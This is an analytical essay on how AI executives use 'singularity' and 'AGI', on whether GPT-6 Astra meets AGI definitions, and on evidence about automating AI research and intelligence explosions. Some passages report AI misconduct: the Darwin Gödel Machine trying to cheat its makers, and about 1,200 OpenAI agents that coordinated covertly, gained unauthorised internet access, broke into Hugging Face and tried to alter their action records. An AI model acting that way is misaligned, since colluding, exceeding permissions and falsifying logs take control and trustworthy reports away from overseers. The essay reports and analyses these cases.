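The heads of the largest AI companies now discuss the singularity in public, and they disagree about the word as much as the transhumanists did. By 2023 OpenAI's leaders were already looking beyond AGI to a far more capable superintelligence. Since then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has avoided the term "AGI" and rejected "the Singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the singularity is gradual and has already begun. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, says we have entered it.

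### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei became interested in AI at college after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, according to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, in a profile reposted on Readwise. He has since dropped the book's vocabulary. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered hype and science-fiction baggage. He also dislikes it when company leaders talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. Geraci makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil and Moravec.

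Amodei writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The engineer-machine would be AGI on the median-human definition but would fall far short of powerful AI, which is closer to superintelligence. Powerful AI's speed alone would make it superhuman in Vinge's weak sense, and millions of copies working together might meet Bostrom's looser 2014 definition, which includes collective superintelligence.

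Amodei uses "the Singularity" for the view that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He rejects both this view and the opposite one, that better minds would add very little. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer biologist. Missing data, chaotic systems, laws and people's habits also limit what intelligence can do. Intelligence can get around some limits in time, for instance by finding laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals, but nobody can remove the limits set by physics.

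Max More made much the same objection in 1998, when he predicted a surge instead of a singularity. Amodei still thinks the discoveries behind most progress in biology, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, could come at least ten times as fast. At that rate, five to ten years would bring fifty to a hundred years' worth of them. In that time, he imagines, people could defeat most diseases and lift billions out of poverty. Although Amodei rejects the word "singularity", this would satisfy Erden's definition of one and fit David Wood's limit of a decade.

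In a footnote on Good's intelligence explosion, he writes that powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that the same diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people might imagine. This argument is less convincing for AI research than for medicine. His best examples involve living things, which grow at their own pace, whereas a program can test another program as fast as the available chips allow.

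Amodei does not use the term AGI in his account. He expects five to ten years of upheaval after the arrival of a machine well above the human level. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the coming "rite of passage" turbulent and inevitable. Fisher and Severini found the same belief in inevitability in Vinge and Kurzweil, whose term "singularity" Amodei had declined to use.

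### Altman's gradual singularity

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman kept the word "singularity" but described a gradual change rather than a sudden one, writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He said that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, though life still looked much as before. He expected people to be amazed by each new ability, then take it for granted and ask for the next.

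Altman describes three feedback loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. Robots may soon be able to build other robots and the factories that make chips. He doesn't say how strong any of these loops is, but he suggests that success would mean doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which is 10 or 120 times as fast. The scientists he mentions had reported being two or three times as productive as before.

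Altman compares the whole process to a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back. This is true at every point on such a curve, so the curve doesn't distinguish 2025 from any other year. He also writes that we are "past the event horizon", which implies that people crossed a specific point, but the essay gives no further fact to show when they crossed it.

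Altman's essay mentions AGI only once, when he remarks how strange it would have sounded in 2020 to predict something close to AGI by 2025. On the usual definition, takeoff cannot start before AGI exists, but Altman thought it had started when the world had only something close to it. He treats AGI as a point in AI's progress that people may pass without noticing, and superintelligence as the goal.

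Altman's critics mostly attacked the word "gentle". The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused him of trying to persuade readers that all would be well when by default it would not. Kahn (2025), writing in Fortune, was willing to believe that we were past the event horizon, but pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code and had tried to cheat its makers. Slow progress, without an intelligence explosion, would not remove the danger either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that faster AI research may still leave safety research and society's ability to respond further behind.

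A year later Altman went further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that he told the Relentless podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Altman probably did not mean to distinguish the singularity from the event horizon, though a traveller falling into a black hole crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the singularity is gradual, as Altman believes, people could treat each new ability as another sign that it has arrived, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

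### Musk's point of no return

Musk had announced the singularity six months earlier, on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University. According to LaPresse (2026), he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" and described it as the moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. In his account, AGI had not yet arrived. Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026) reports that he thought the real question was what the next three to seven years would look like as AGI arrived.

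His other statements that winter are hard to reconcile with this one. The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) quotes him at Davos in January as saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by the end of the following year at the latest. So he said that people had entered the singularity before AI had surpassed them, although his description of the singularity included AI surpassing them. In February, he said that a website where AI agents talk to each other was the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). The statements are consistent only if the singularity is a long period that starts before AGI and superintelligence and includes both.

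Musk also has a poor record on dates. Electrek (2026), a site that covers electric cars, notes that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when that did not happen. Electrek suspects that he wanted to draw attention away from Tesla's falling sales. Both points are good reasons not to treat his announcement as evidence, though neither refutes him.

People can at least check the claim that a "point of no return" has passed, which means that nobody can now stop the process. In July 2026 Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on a test of their hacking skills. Instead, they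 coordinated on a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, replied that in a singularity the machines would also set their own goals and could sustain themselves. These agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, adds that a person started the test and that a physical barrier to the internet would have prevented the attack. Both men are right that people could still stop the agents. But nobody had told the agents to organise themselves across the barriers between them, so the case shows a temporary lapse of control.

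Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined "singularity", which is slightly unfair to Musk. He then tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. He argues that technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch AI off. People have not yet merged with machines, which Kurzweil expects them to do, and Marcus doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee. Nobody has built Good's ultraintelligent machine either, which Marcus regards as a step beyond AGI. He also judges that current systems could do at most two of ten tasks from a bet he had made about expert-level AI.

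He also points out that companies which had boasted of replacing workers with AI were hiring again. This is evidence against an age of abundance, but we can learn little from it about whether AI is speeding up AI research, where a feedback loop would appear first. Marcus's list does little to refute Altman's version, because a gradual singularity does not require any of these things to have happened yet.

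### New names for the next step

While these men argued about the singularity, AI companies and the researchers around them increasingly used other terms. Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". Anthropic published a report in June 2026 on its progress toward "recursive self-improvement". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* notes a workshop on the same subject at ICML 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, summarised the paper by Chan and colleagues in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which warns of superintelligent systems without mentioning AGI.

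The change in vocabulary is partly practical. A company that thinks it has nearly built AGI needs a name for what comes next. Recursive self-improvement is also easier to investigate than a singularity, because a company can measure how much of its research its AI systems do. Bostrom replaced "singularity" with more exact terms in 2014, and still uses "AGI" for what the companies are trying to build. Some of the companies' documents now omit the term "AGI" too.

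### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as predicting that people who look back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

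OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The model Astra moved closer to this definition. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a workflow of many steps. According to EconoTimes (2026), a financial news site, OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. As of 28 October, nobody had shown that Astra met the Charter's definition.

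Much of the dispute concerned another test, ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, each using different software to connect the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carried forward only the notes Astra saved, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. Human testers can solve every game, but Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of the levels.

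The standard software lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies fairly. But the higher score seems more relevant to the question of AGI, since people playing a game also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

Even so, ARC Prize declined to call the result proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. According to Live Science, its organisers said that the closed, deterministic games do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. They designed the test so that a low score would reveal a gap between people and machines. A perfect score shows only that there is no such gap in this kind of game.

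Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model was probably a genuine advance but did not consider it proof of AGI. ARC Prize had found that Astra built explicit symbolic models of the world, an approach he had advocated for years. He expected the model to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended ones. He also said that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust its new ability was.

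Whether Astra counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. It may be close to the median-human standard, at least for work on a computer. No one has shown that it meets the Charter's standard or ARC Prize's, both of which cover far more than any of these tests.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

Companies have begun to measure their own use of AI in research. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In the same figures, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already put AI's share of the programming for Anthropic's products at 90% in January, so figures for code vary with what people count.

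Even if AI did its 26% of the work instantly, and people did the other 74% no faster than before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger, but the 26% share alone does not show that an explosion has begun.

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI took over nearly all AI research. The group includes researchers from universities and rival companies, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, while a chip factory takes years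 to build.

The mechanism is a growing AI workforce. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. These AI researchers would then make the programs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. At full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

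Chan and colleagues argue that this would matter because progress would slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth of their researchers. It probably would, since chips would sit idle. But this doesn't show that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up to the same degree, because a company with too many researchers has some of them waiting for chips.

They examine that problem and several others:

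| Possible brake | Evidence that Chan and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Improvements get harder to find | Estimates from three areas of AI research suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to outrun this |
| Experiments need chips | Mixed; no explosion is possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs |
| Training needs data | Internet text will grow too slowly after 2028, but systems can learn from their own checked attempts in mathematics and coding |
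| Some tasks resist automation | In theory, fast enough automation of the rest could overcome this; there are no direct measurements |
| Training takes time | Runs can last three months or more; nobody knows how far companies can get round this |

The first row depends on r, the returns to research effort, which corresponds to λ/(1 − φ) in the economists' growth equation and has the same threshold of one. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate was about one, so it is not yet clear whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

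The last row could matter as much. Chalmers's series of machines, each 10% more intelligent than the last, would take 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. If each generation required one three-month training run, the series would take more than twelve years. Larger steps, or improvements to a model after its main training, would shorten this.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady. Pachocki put his name to the paper two months after his chief executive said we were in the singularity. Both claims can be true only if a singularity does not require an intelligence explosion.

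### What follows if Astra is AGI

If Brockman is right that AGI arrived on 3 September 2026, and "singularity" means the creation of AGI, then the singularity happened that day. Human life was not transformed beyond recognition, so anyone who keeps this definition has to give up what made the word interesting. Altman and Musk can hardly use this definition, because both said that the singularity had begun before Astra's launch.

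The causal claim is still tenable in its slower forms. Chalmers allowed decades between AGI and superintelligence, so a few quiet months do not count against him. They count much more against the singularity hypothesis that Bostrom described in 2003, in which the last stage would take perhaps a matter of days. Nearly eight weeks after Astra's launch, EconoTimes was still reporting on whether it met OpenAI's definition of AGI. A defender could reply that people intervened. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and that AI executives had called for a slowdown. Chalmers's argument allows for such decisions, but the more often people make them, the less AGI by itself determines what happens next.

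Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, which would allow a fairer test of the claim that AGI causes a singularity. If AI did that and progress continued at its old pace for several years, it would be strong evidence against the claim.

If AGI arrived around 2026, Kurzweil's date for it would be about three years too late, and his singularity of 2045 would still be some nineteen years away. Musk's dates put the singularity eight months before AGI. If they are right, AGI cannot have caused the singularity to begin, though it might still cause most of what follows.

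### What follows if it is not

If Astra falls short of AGI, those who define the singularity as AGI must say that Altman and Musk announced it too early. Their causal claim is untested because the supposed cause has not occurred.

There is some evidence, however, against the claim that AGI is *necessary* for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and its results are often easy to measure. They add that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Anthropic's share rose to 26% with systems that, on this assumption, are not AGI. If the share kept rising and research sped up with it, an intelligence explosion could begin without AGI.

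Such an explosion would probably produce AGI along the way, perhaps within months. The two would then arrive at nearly the same time, as many transhumanists have expected, but the explosion would have caused AGI, not the reverse. Yudkowsky described this order of events in 1998, when he argued that a seed AI could be far below human level.
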